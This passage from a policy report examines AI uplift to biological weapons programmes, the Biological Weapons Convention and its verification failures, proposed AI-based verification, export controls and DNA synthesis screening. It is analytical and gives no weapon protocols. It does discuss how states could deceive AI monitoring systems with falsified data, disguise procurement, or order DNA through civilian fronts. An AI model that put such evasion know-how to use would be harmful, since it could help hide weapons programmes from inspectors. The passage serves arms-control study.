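A lone individual gains almost nothing because their chance of success is so small that it stays tiny even when multiplied many times. An established programme also gains little because it has little room to improve. The total risk also depends on how many actors try. With these numbers, 1,000 individuals would together add 0.4 expected successes, more than three times what one weak state would add. The value of u surely differs between actors. It could be much higher for an isolated beginner, or below 1 for a team that trusts bad advice.

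Bad management could also keep a weak state's chance of success low, however much AI helps. Specialists seem to expect such obstacles to offset much of any gain in skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found novices five times as successful with AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double, though that would still be serious.

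The METR essay calls for researchers to begin designing trials of expert teams, though it says these will be harder to recruit for and to judge than trials of novices. A trial more relevant to weak states would form teams of recent graduates with one experienced scientist each, give them months instead of weeks to do harmless work, and compare teams with and without AI.

### What restrictions keep from weaker actors

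Weaker actors have fewer ways round a restriction on AI. A lone beginner cannot train or steal a model, and is unlikely to have colleagues who could answer a question that a chatbot refuses. Lee and colleagues found that the leading closed models frequently refused questions and tasks that carried some risk. An experienced biologist could do such a task another way.

A government with few experts falls between the beginner and the established programme. It can afford the hardware to run a large open-weight model but probably cannot train a comparable one, so it depends on what developers in other countries publish. Restricting closed models could keep a certain kind of help from such a state altogether, but only until an open-weight model it can download offers the same help. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months in general ability. If the same were true in biology,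 which nobody has measured, some open models would already match the older Claude models that Anthropic places above CB-1.

The case for restrictions is strongest where AI would make the difference between failure and success, but even there a restriction prevents the weapon only until an open model is capable enough to make the same difference. Small groups would remain at a disadvantage for longer than states, because they would struggle to run the largest models themselves and would have to rent computing power from a company that might notice what they were doing.

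Publishing a model's weights is also hard to undo. The METR essay accepts that a developer might release a closed model before a long trial is complete, because the developer can still tighten its safeguards if the trial reveals a problem. Nobody can tighten the safeguards on copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. For weak states and small groups, the most important decision may be whether a developer publishes a model's weights.

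## The Biological Weapons Convention and the difficulty of verifying it

The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons programmes whatever tools the scientists use, so it still binds governments that can get round restrictions on AI, apart from the few that never joined. But it gives members no dependable way to find out whether a government is cheating, and four decades of attempts to provide one have mostly failed. The latest proposal, from the United States, is to use AI to check compliance.

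### What members promise

Members promise in Article I never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. The promise also covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents in war or for other hostile purposes.

| Article | What members must or may do |
|---|---|
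| II | Destroy existing weapons, or turn them to peaceful use, within nine months of the treaty taking effect |
| III | Not pass such weapons to anyone or help anyone to make them |
| IV | Prohibit and prevent the same acts on their own territory |
| V | Consult one another about problems |
| VI | Complain to the UN Security Council about a breach, and cooperate with any investigation it starts |
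| VII | Help a member that the Council decides a breach has put in danger |
| X | Share biological knowledge and equipment for peaceful purposes |

Article I does not mention using the weapons, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned that in war. In 1996 the members agreed that the BWC effectively forbids use as well.

The treaty defines biological weapons by their purpose because a list of banned organisms would soon be out of date. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) argues that this makes the definition future-proof. If someone used a design tool to create a new microbe and a government wanted it as a weapon, the ban would already cover it. But the paper also identifies the difficulty of proving malicious intent as the treaty's critical weakness. Although inspectors could measure how much of an agent a laboratory holds, they would have to infer its purpose from whether the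 amounts, equipment and secrecy fit the official explanation.

Several of the other articles depend on the good faith of the government they are supposed to restrain. The treaty required members to destroy their weapons but did not provide for anyone to observe the destruction. National laws under Article IV are useful against terrorists and rogue scientists, but a government will not enforce them against its own secret programme. A country under biological attack can ask for help under Article VII, but the other members have no obligation to help until the Security Council decides that a breach of the treaty has put that country in danger. No country has ever invoked Article VII.

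### Why there are no inspectors

Britain's first draft of the treaty, in 1969, would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged biological attacks. The Soviet Union resisted inspections, as it did in most arms talks of the period. The text that Moscow and Washington agreed on in 1971 left all investigations to the Security Council, where both had a veto. The United States could accept this partly because it had already renounced its own biological weapons and thought them of little military value, so it expected to lose little if others cheated. The Soviet Union later broke the treaty with a weapons programme that showed this expectation could be badly wrong.

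Without inspectors, each government has to rely on its own intelligence, and its officials may disagree about what that intelligence shows. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Names Alleged Treaty Violators* describes a split in Washington in 2005 over the State Department's allegation against Cuba. The intelligence agencies unanimously held that it was unclear whether Cuba had an offensive effort or had ever had one, although they and the State Department presumably had access to much the same evidence.

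Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls the convention essentially "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". Richard Guthrie, an independent observer who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, accepts in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the treaty lacks institutions and formal verification. But he points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. The treaty's effect is hard to prove, since governments may have lost interest for the reasons Cross and Carus give. Still, a ban can discourage a programme without detecting it, because it forces the government to work under the burdens of secrecy.

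### Russia's complaint to the Security Council

No member used the complaint procedure in Article VI for 50 years, until Russia did in 2022. Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military-biological laboratories. It began with a formal consultation under Article V that September, which ended without agreement. In October it complained to the Security Council and asked for a commission to investigate. The resolution needed nine of the Council's 15 votes, but on 2 November only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

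Russia's evidence had convinced almost nobody, so the vote doesn't show how the Council would treat a well-founded complaint. But even if all ten abstainers had backed Russia, any of the three opponents could have vetoed the resolution. Russia and China could likewise veto a resolution on a complaint against themselves, however good the evidence. They are two of the four countries that the State Department now suspects or accuses. The other two, North Korea and Iran, have close ties with Russia, which in 2024 vetoed the renewal of the UN panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea. Article VI is therefore least likely to work against the states that currently cause most concern.

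Russia's charges did have one useful effect. According to the Arms Control Association, they helped prompt members to start discussing verification again.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

The best evidence of what biological inspectors can achieve comes from Iraq, where they had far greater powers than any treaty gives them. When Iraq built its biological weapons, it had signed the BWC but not ratified it. After the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give them up as a condition of the ceasefire and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to supervise this. UNSCOM's inspectors could go anywhere without notice, take samples, copy documents, question staff, install cameras and fly over the country. Oil sanctions were to continue until Iraq complied, and the United States and its allies were prepared to bomb the country when it obstructed the inspectors.

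Even so, Iraq took more than four years to admit what it had done. In April 1991 it told the UN that it had no biological weapons. When the first biological inspection team arrived that August, officials acknowledged some military research but called it defensive. Inspectors also visited al-Hakam, the main production plant, and were told it was for making animal feed. They found nothing there to disprove this, because the equipment suited either purpose.

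Trade records did more to expose the programme than visits. By early 1995 UNSCOM had learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported much more growth medium, the nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria, than its hospitals needed. Iraq could not explain where the rest had gone. In July it admitted producing agents for weapons but denied filling any weapons with them. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads. The inspectors had forced the main admission a month before Kamel left, although people often credit him with exposing the programme. UNSCOM demolished al-Hakam in 1996.

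Iraq claimed to have destroyed its biological weapons secretly in 1991, but had few records to prove it. When UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, they still could not confirm that no weapons remained. That doubt helped the American and British governments argue for the 2003 invasion. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed most of the stock soon after the Gulf War, as it had claimed. Inspectors can prove that a programme exists by finding part of it, but to show that a large country has no programme, they would have to rule out every place where it could be.

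Few governments would accept such inspections unless they had just lost a war. Press reports in 1999 that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq made the idea even less attractive. Countries concede much less voluntarily. In September 1992, for example, Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to exchange visits to biological sites. American and British teams went to several civilian facilities in Russia, and Russian teams made return visits, but the process broke down within a few years because the three governments could not agree on access to military laboratories.

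### The protocol of 2001

While UNSCOM was working in Iraq, BWC members were negotiating a milder system for everyone. The talks began in 1995, and by 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. The draft would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have visited randomly selected declared sites, with advance notice, and asked for clarification if a declaration looked wrong. A member that suspected a breach could have requested an investigation of a facility or a suspicious outbreak, subject to approval by a council of member states.

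In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft and withdrew its support for the talks, which then ended. According to the Arms Control Association, officials said the measures were too weak to detect wrongdoing and did too little to protect American companies from industrial espionage. They also worried that visitors would learn about weaknesses in American biodefence.

These objections are difficult to meet together because inspectors with more access would catch more cheats but also see more commercial and military secrets. This is the problem behind Volpe's "dead zone". Supporters of the protocol, who included most of America's European allies, replied that nobody expected it to catch every violation. They argued that a cheat would have to invent a civilian explanation for each site and keep it consistent for visitors from year to year, and that any mistake could justify an investigation.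 They also pointed out that chemical companies already accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose rules let companies cover sensitive equipment. Some critics added that American negotiators had themselves pressed for weaker measures before objecting that the measures were weak.

Iraq's record supports each side on one point. The visit to al-Hakam, a site whose purpose Iraq had disguised, revealed little, and the protocol's visitors would have had much less freedom than UNSCOM. But the declarations were very useful because they gave inspectors specific claims to check against the suppliers' records. The protocol would probably have caught a careless government or made cheating harder. It would have been much less likely to expose a programme as well hidden as the Soviet one.

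Some of the technical limits have eased since then. Revill (2024), in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, notes that investigators may now be able to use open sources, such as commercial satellite images, and microbial forensics, which looks for clues to a microbe's origin. Neither was available to negotiators in the late 1990s. Revill adds that a gap remains between what is technically possible and what member states will accept.

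### Declarations that nobody checks

Since 1987 members have relied instead on annual declarations called confidence-building measures. Governments fill in standard forms about their high-containment laboratories, biodefence work, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws and any past weapons programme. Fluegel describes these reports as voluntary. Members have agreed to submit them every year, but a large minority send nothing and face no penalty.

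The treaty has a permanent staff of a few people in the UN's Geneva office, compared with several hundred at the OPCW. They collect and circulate the declaration forms but have no authority to check them. A government can therefore leave out the sites that matter most, as the United States accuses Russia of doing. Even an honest declaration may not reassure a rival, who cannot know that it is complete. False declarations can still be useful, because they commit a government to an account that a defector, a photograph or a shipping record might later contradict.

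### The Working Group since 2023

In 2022 the members tried again by setting up a Working Group to prepare recommendations for their next five-yearly review conference, in 2027. The group covers seven topics: peaceful cooperation and assistance, scientific developments, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, help for countries under attack, and the treaty's organisation and finances. Every decision needs consensus, so one government can block it. The group's chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, said polarised foreign policy was the biggest gap in the control of biological weapons, according to Asianet Newsable.

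The group had planned to finish its report in December 2025 but did not. The annual meeting of all members followed and lasted one day. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that Russia raised the same procedural objections as in the two previous years. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia.

The ninth session, from 17 to 21 August 2026, made more progress. By its end, delegates had at least provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report's text, according to CBW Events. That figure is a poor measure of how close they are to a deal. Under the rules of the negotiation, no government has to honour its agreement to any paragraph unless the members adopt the whole report, and the disputed remainder includes some of the hardest questions, such as trade restrictions and the role of consensus in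 any new bodies. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two countries that have objected to the general direction of the draft in recent sessions.

The members have reserved the five negotiating days left after August for the tenth session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, which had not begun as of early December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie reports that some delegates have privately begun to ask whether a different forum might work better, and he considers the Geneva Protocol the obvious choice. The Protocol would suit investigations of alleged attacks, but it does not ban developing or holding the weapons.

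Even a successful session would not create an inspectorate. The draft would establish one body to advise on science and another to support peaceful cooperation, and would open another round of talks on compliance and verification. Meyer wants the 2027 conference to put some decisions into effect immediately, because otherwise they might have to wait for the next one in 2032. If open-weight AI models continue to trail closed ones by only months, several generations of models will become freely available before the members agree on any inspections.

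### The American proposal for AI-based verification

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was surprising because the United States had been reluctant to discuss verification since 2001. According to Fluegel, Russia called the idea "brilliant".

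The administration has published little about how the system would work. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a specialist who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, describes an event that American officials held in Geneva in December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early and investigate who was responsible for an attack. He said only that AI could "possibly support" eventual verification measures, and he did not mention AI when he closed by calling for new thinking on verification. Officials avoided questions about how they would test such a system or keep people's confidence in it.

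Other specialists have described specific uses for AI. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* considers systems that monitor dual-use research, procurement networks, satellite images and open sources. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, begin their list of uses with searching genetic data for signs of unusual engineering. SIPRI's *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026) suggests that AI could flag inconsistencies in a government's reports, though members do not yet use AI for treaty reporting.

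If suppliers' records had been available in digital form in 1991, software might have found within days that Iraq had imported more growth medium than its hospitals could use. Comparing such records is laborious, and software does this kind of work well. But software can examine only the records it is given, and UNSCOM obtained these because it had a mandate from the Security Council and help from other governments.

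### False alarms

An AI system that searched the whole world for weapons programmes would mostly flag innocent sites, because there are so many more of them. Let p be the share of sites that do weapons work, t the share of those that the system flags, and f the share of innocent sites that it flags by mistake. Then:

share of flags that are correct = (p × t) ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 sites do weapons work (p = 0.001). A system that flags 90% of those and 1% of the innocent ones would flag nine weapons sites and about 100 innocent ones, so only 8% of its flags would be correct. The table varies these invented figures.

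| Innocent sites flagged by mistake | Weapons sites flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1% | 20%, because most hide successfully | 2 | 100 | 2% |

Combining different kinds of data would help. Suppose one system used satellite images and another used trade records, each as accurate as the system in the second row. If their errors were independent, both would flag about eight weapons sites and one innocent site. In practice, their errors would overlap. A new vaccine plant may look suspicious in satellite images, buy the same equipment as a weapons plant and employ people who study dangerous microbes, all because it makes vaccines.

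Nobody could measure t and f with much confidence, either. Developers usually train and test a detector on many known examples, but there are too few known state programmes for that, and most predate digital records. A detector trained on them might miss a modern programme that used automation to operate with few staff.

Whether false alarms matter depends on how they can be followed up. An analyst who receives 109 flags can examine each one and discard most of them, which is much better than starting with 10,000 sites. The 2001 protocol would have let members go further and ask for clarification or an investigation. Under the present treaty, a government with a suspicious result can only request an explanation, which the other side may refuse to give, or go to the Security Council. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*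 argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to, though it could help them compare and interpret information.

### Deception and trust

A government that knew what the system looked for could try to avoid detection. In the second part of their article, DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025) warn that AI that identifies anomalies can also help people remove or hide them. An adversary could feed false public-health data into the system to disguise an outbreak, or to invent one and waste investigators' time. States can do this more easily than private groups because they produce much of the data, including health statistics, customs records and the declarations.

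Hiding a programme can itself leave signs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American scientists had stopped publishing about nuclear fission. AI could look for similar gaps across millions of biology papers, such as a productive team that suddenly stops publishing. Scientists also stop because they have joined a company, lost their funding or retired, so this would add to the false alarms. But a state would find it harder to falsify several independent sources of evidence at once than to falsify one, especially if some belonged to foreign suppliers or satellite companies.

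Trust may be a greater obstacle to AI verification than accuracy. DiEuliis and colleagues expect some governments to reject it because they fear espionage, want to keep control of their data or cannot see how the system reaches its conclusions. They also warn that someone could fabricate evidence to accuse a rival. Russia's 2022 complaint shows that a government will bring a weak case if it sees a political advantage, and an AI system's finding might make such a case look more objective. China and Russia would be unlikely to accept a finding from an American model that they could not examine. If the United States let them examine it, they could learn how to evade it.

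*How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* therefore recommends purpose-built systems that outsiders can audit and people continue to supervise. An international body could run one on data that members had agreed to share, and publish its results with the reasons for each flag. Members would still have to agree on who built the system, what data it received and who could see its findings. Much the same questions divided them in the 1990s.

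Fluegel thinks that supporters of the treaty should worry less about the technical merits of Trump's proposal and take advantage of his interest. He suggests that the United States could give poorer countries AI tools to help with biomedical research and annual declarations. This would do little to expose a government determined to lie, but fuller declarations from honest countries would give analysts a better record of what normal biology looks like and help them recognise some of the innocent sites that a computer had flagged.

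## Export controls on biological materials and equipment

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, but it leaves each government to stop its own companies and universities from doing so. Exporting countries mostly do this by requiring licences. A licensing officer can examine a sale before the goods leave without access to the buyer's laboratories, whereas the need for such access has defeated attempts to verify the treaty. But export controls only affect governments that need something from abroad.

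### How a government checks a sale

Export controls on biological materials and equipment usually follow lists agreed by the Australia Group, an informal body of 42 countries and the European Union. Three of its five lists concern biology, covering human and animal pathogens and toxins, plant pathogens, and dual-use equipment with related software and technology. The lists have no legal force until each member writes them into national law. A company that wants to export a listed item then applies to its own government for a licence.

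Suppose a company wants to sell a large fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes, to a vaccine institute abroad. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), officials consider whether the stated use makes sense, whether the buyer has diverted goods before, and what other biological work the buyer's country does. They also check whether any middleman can produce an authenticated certificate naming the final user, and seek some assurance that the buyer will not resell the fermenter. They should refuse the sale if persuasive information suggests the fermenter is meant for a weapons programme, or if the risk of diversion is significant. In practice, most members refuse very few applications.

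A buyer refused in one country may try another, so members tell one another about refusals. A member must consult the government that refused a sale before approving an essentially identical one to the same buyer. The member can still approve the sale afterwards, because each government keeps the final decision.

The lists can't include everything a programme might use, since much of it is ordinary laboratory equipment. Members therefore also have catch-all rules for unlisted goods. An exporter needs a licence if its government warns that the buyer may want the goods for biological weapons. If the exporter already knows this, it must tell the government. These rules can cover almost any item, but they apply only when somebody already suspects the buyer.

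### The Australia Group

The Australia Group first met in 1985, after a United Nations investigation into the use of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war found that precursor chemicals and equipment had come from several Western countries. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) says the group began with 15 countries and covered only chemical weapons until it added biological weapons in 1991. Australia is the permanent chair, and its foreign ministry provides a small secretariat. The group has no inspectors and cannot penalise a member that licenses a sale it should have refused.

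Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new entry on the lists or a new member. Brockmann still finds that the group has agreed on changes to its lists more consistently than the three similar groups for nuclear, missile and conventional military technology, which, unlike this one, include Russia. Members apply the changes to companies through national rules. For example, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Chemicals and Biological Agents Updated* describes American amendments in 2024 that carried out the group's decisions, including a new control on machines that synthesise peptides (short protein chains).

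Russia's absence makes it easier for the members to agree, but it leaves an important potential supplier outside the group. China, which has a large biotechnology industry, is also outside. Since 2007 the group has admitted only Mexico, in 2013, and India, in 2018. Other countries can declare that they follow its rules without joining. Kazakhstan did so in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro followed in 2025, according to the Australia Group (2026). Many more use the group's lists without making any declaration.

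### Resolution 1540

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, legally requires all states to maintain "appropriate effective" controls on exports and on goods passing through their territory. It aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, which it defines as people or organisations not acting under the lawful authority of any state. A government's own biological weapons programme falls outside that definition, although the BWC prohibits it.

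The resolution can still hinder a state programme, because an agent buying equipment for a foreign ministry has to get past the same licensing office as one buying for a terrorist group. Brockmann reports that the number of countries with export controls has risen significantly since 2004, helped by American and European training programmes, and that most of these countries have based their control lists on the Australia Group's. But a country with a good list may still have few customs officers who can recognise the items on it.

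### What Iraq bought, and what it found at home

Iraq made its purchases before most of these rules existed. UNMOVIC, the United Nations inspectorate that replaced UNSCOM, established that Iraq had dealt with more than 200 foreign suppliers between the mid-1970s and 1990 (UNMOVIC, 2005). That figure seems to cover all of Iraq's weapons programmes, not just the biological one. According to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, the programmes depended heavily on imports, from single items to licensed technology for complete factories. Suppliers regarded the oil-rich government as a solid business partner.

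Countries had no shared list of biological items at the time, so a sale that one country controlled might need no permission in another. Licensing offices also had no regular way to learn that a foreign counterpart suspected the same buyer. The Australia Group did not adopt its common guidelines, with their catch-all rule, until 2002.

Some sales to Iraq were licensed. In 1986 and 1988, an American culture collection supplied disease-causing bacteria to the University of Baghdad and Iraq's trade ministry with the approval of the US Commerce Department, at a time when Washington was seeking closer relations with Iraq. The goods already needed a licence and officials granted it, so a better control list would not have prevented these sales.

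Iraq obtained some of its equipment at home. Its biological programme grew considerably after it moved to the Technical Research Centre, which answered to Hussein Kamel. According to the United Nations (2005), the programme then took over a plant at al-Taji that had been set up to make protein from microbes. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq moved eight tanks from a veterinary vaccine plant to al-Hakam in 1987 or 1988. In 1990 Iraq made at least 39 mobile tanks, and possibly 70, that it could readily have converted into fermenters, according to a passage of the group's report reprinted in the Washington Examiner.

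By most accounts Iraq had also ordered large fermenters from a Swiss company, which never received an export licence for them. The refusal may have pushed Iraq towards its own vaccine plants, but the dates are too close together to be sure. A general UN trade embargo followed in August 1990, when al-Hakam was already producing. The Iraqi case therefore shows clearly what a government can do without effective controls, and how it can turn to civilian industry when a purchase fails. It is a poor test of the present controls, which came too late to affect the main purchases.

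Controls on equipment also do little to limit the supply of trained scientists, whom the Iraq Survey Group considered the essential element of a biological programme. The Australia Group's guidelines cover "intangible" transfers, such as sending technical information by email, but licensing cannot undo what a scientist has already learned during an ordinary degree abroad.

### Evidence of effect

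Nobody has published a good measurement of how long export controls have delayed any biological weapons programme. Australia Group members keep their refusals confidential, and nobody can count the purchases that a government never attempted because it expected a refusal. A low refusal rate could mean that most buyers are honest, that dishonest ones stay away, or that licensing officers fail to notice them. The fall in the number of programmes doesn't settle the question either, because it began before the group controlled any biological items.

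Export controls can plausibly delay a programme that needs a specialised machine made by few companies. The buyer has to find another supplier, use a middleman or build a substitute, which may work less well. Iraq's use of a vaccine plant suggests that the delay can be short for common equipment, though it would probably be longer for a country without vaccine plants it could use. A sale to a vaccine plant is also easier to justify, and the licensing officer who approves it cannot control what the government does with the plant ten years later.

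Export controls probably also make a biological weapons programme more expensive. A front company needs staff, a plausible business and bank accounts, and a middleman will want payment for the risk. But there are no reliable figures for how much more biological programmes have paid as a result. The extra cost may be small for a national budget even when it would be prohibitive for a small group.

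The best evidence on export controls concerns their role in making purchases visible, even when they do not stop a sale. Trade records did much to expose Iraq's programme. According to a UN account republished by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a review in autumn 1994 of Iraq's purchases strengthened UNSCOM's suspicion of al-Hakam and led to further inspections and interviews with more than 50 Iraqi personnel.

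That success depended on suppliers and their governments cooperating years after the event, and some did not. In January 1999 UNSCOM was still waiting for some governments to send information it needed to verify Iraq's account of its foreign purchases, according to the United Nations (1999). A modern licensing system records the buyer and the stated purpose at the time of sale, and members now meet to discuss suspicious purchasing. This should make a programme that buys abroad easier to spot, but one that uses domestic suppliers leaves no such record in another country.

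Industry has also spread to more countries since the 1980s. A government whose own companies make fermenters, growth media and laboratory instruments need not import most of what the lists cover, so export controls mainly deny it the few items that remain hard to copy. The controls are a greater obstacle to a state with little industry, which is also most likely to lack experts.

### The quarrel over peaceful exchange

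Article III of the BWC, which bans helping anyone to make biological weapons, is in tension with Article X, which promises "the fullest possible exchange" for peaceful purposes. A fermenter could fall under either article, depending on the buyer's intentions, and governments disagree about who should judge them.

Non-aligned countries, most of them developing states outside the old Cold War alliances, have objected to the group since its early years. According to Brockmann, they argued that a similar promise in the Chemical Weapons Convention would make barriers to trade in chemicals inadmissible. The same dispute became a major obstacle in negotiations on a BWC protocol. Their complaint is partly about fairness. A self-selected group makes rules in private that affect countries with no vote in it, and its members can then refuse to sell to a vaccine maker in a country that has complied with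 the BWC. Some non-aligned governments have proposed a procedure for contesting refusals, which would take the final decision away from the exporter.

The group's members reply that they cannot keep their promise under Article III without checking what they sell. In a 2002 statement republished by the Acronym Institute, they argued that licensing lets legitimate trade grow "unhampered by proliferation fears", because sellers can trust their customers. The guidelines also state that they are not meant to impede trade that could not contribute to weapons. The group offers to help other countries draft export laws, and presents this help as a form of the cooperation promised in Article X. Brockmann cites research suggesting that countries that adopt comprehensive controls benefit economically, because exporters become more willing to sell them advanced technology.

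China has taken the dispute to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolutions on "peaceful uses" in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Many governments understood them as criticism of the export control groups. Brockmann thinks they also attracted countries with grievances about sanctions and individual licensing decisions. No Australia Group member voted for any of the three, but Kazakhstan, which had declared that it follows the group's rules, supported them all. India abstained each time. It belongs to both the group and the Non-Aligned Movement, so a government can adopt the controls without giving up the wider complaint.

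The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme while it was a party to the BWC, so exporting states are right that membership is poor evidence that a buyer is harmless. That doesn't justify every refusal, and controls can still harm honest laboratories. A licence that arrives six months late can hold up vaccine work even if the sale eventually goes through, and nobody has published a good measure of the harm these delays do. A procedure for contesting refusals would address part of the complaint, but exporting states might then have to reveal the intelligence behind a decision, which they would be reluctant to do for a suspected weapons programme.

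### American controls on biotechnology instruments

A recent American rule controls equipment for studying biology as well as equipment for producing agents. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) took effect on 16 January 2025. It covers advanced flow cytometers and cell sorters, which measure and separate individual cells, and certain mass spectrometers specially designed to analyse whole proteins. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025), the rule moved these instruments into a new category of the American control list with stricter licence requirements.

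The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, gave AI as one reason for the rule. It described the instruments as "highly suitable for generating large, detailed biological datasets", which users can study to learn how cells and molecules work. According to WilmerHale (2025), the bureau also warned in the rule that biotechnology combined with AI and biological design tools could strengthen the armed forces of "countries of concern" and make novel weapons easier to design and use. The concern is sensible in principle, since design tools depend on good data. But the same data help in developing medicines, and the public justification does not show that anyone has used these instruments for a weapon.

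The rule binds exporters of items under American jurisdiction, including people abroad who re-export American instruments. It does not bind foreign governments, and it cannot recall machines that laboratories already own. Companies in Japan and Europe make comparable instruments, so a determined buyer may have other suppliers unless governments there impose similar controls. States that can make their own instruments lose little, but others could find it harder to expand their laboratories or obtain American parts for the machines they have. No published study has measured whether the rule has slowed any country's biological research or weapons programme.

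The rule also gives critics of export controls a new argument. FDD (2025), a Washington research institute, described it as targeting China's access to critical components for its biotechnology sector. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security* places such measures among a growing set of American restrictions on investment, data and government purchasing, adopted for commercial as well as military reasons. Officials in Washington may sincerely hold both motives, but a developing country that hears both will find it harder to believe that a refused licence is only about weapons, and the Australia Group needs such countries to adopt its lists voluntarily.

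### Rules on ordering synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA made to a sequence they specify instead of obtaining a natural sample. In synthesis screening, the companies that sell this DNA check the requested sequence against those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and can also check the customer. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to efforts that followed the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. Companies began to screen orders voluntarily in the mid-2000s.

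The Biden administration's 2024 framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening told federally funded scientists to buy from suppliers that followed its recommended practices. But it set no mandatory rules for suppliers or customers outside federally funded research, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. AI made screening more urgent. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who signed an open letter asking Congress to make it a legal requirement, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

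On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter DNA screening policy, 15 months after the deadline in the executive order that called for it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA or RNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and keep records for at least eight years. The software providers must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. NIST will now test suppliers that vouched for themselves under the 2024 framework.

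The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A violation can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years and can count against the whole institution. New benchtop machines may run only jobs that an approved screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Without this rule, a machine inside a laboratory would escape the checks that apply to a company's orders.

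Private companies, individuals and laboratories without federal money do not have to comply with the policy. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, and bills in both chambers would do much of this. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) that the policy also leaves out machines that laboratories already own, and that synthesis is only one of many ways to alter an organism. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy because he thinks it makes misuse harder, but he finds some of its key terms vague. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will receive enough money to do so much work so quickly.

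American screening requirements do not directly affect a foreign state that has its own synthesis machines or controls its domestic suppliers. China has large DNA synthesis companies, so a government programme there would not need an American one. The requirements could affect a weaker state that orders from abroad, but only if suppliers apply the same checks to customers they don't have to screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American requirements may spread in this way because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

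Even if every supplier screened DNA orders, a government could order through a civilian institute with a good reason to study the organism. The supplier would have to judge the order's purpose from much the same evidence as a licensing officer reviewing the sale of a fermenter, and would be unlikely to refuse unless someone already suspected the institute. But unlike making the DNA on the government's own machine, ordering it would leave a record outside the government's control.

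## How proposed AI controls compare with biological ones

Export licences and DNA screening work only where a government has to buy from someone else. Developers of the largest AI models also depend on suppliers, because they need thousands of advanced chips that few companies make. Some researchers therefore think governments could police an AI treaty better than they police the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Others expect an AI treaty to fail for much the same reasons as the BWC's inspection talks. Most of the proposals have wider aims than controlling biological weapons, such as preventing military surprise, so an AI treaty could achieve its aims and still do little to hinder a weapons programme.

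### Two tests of a technology

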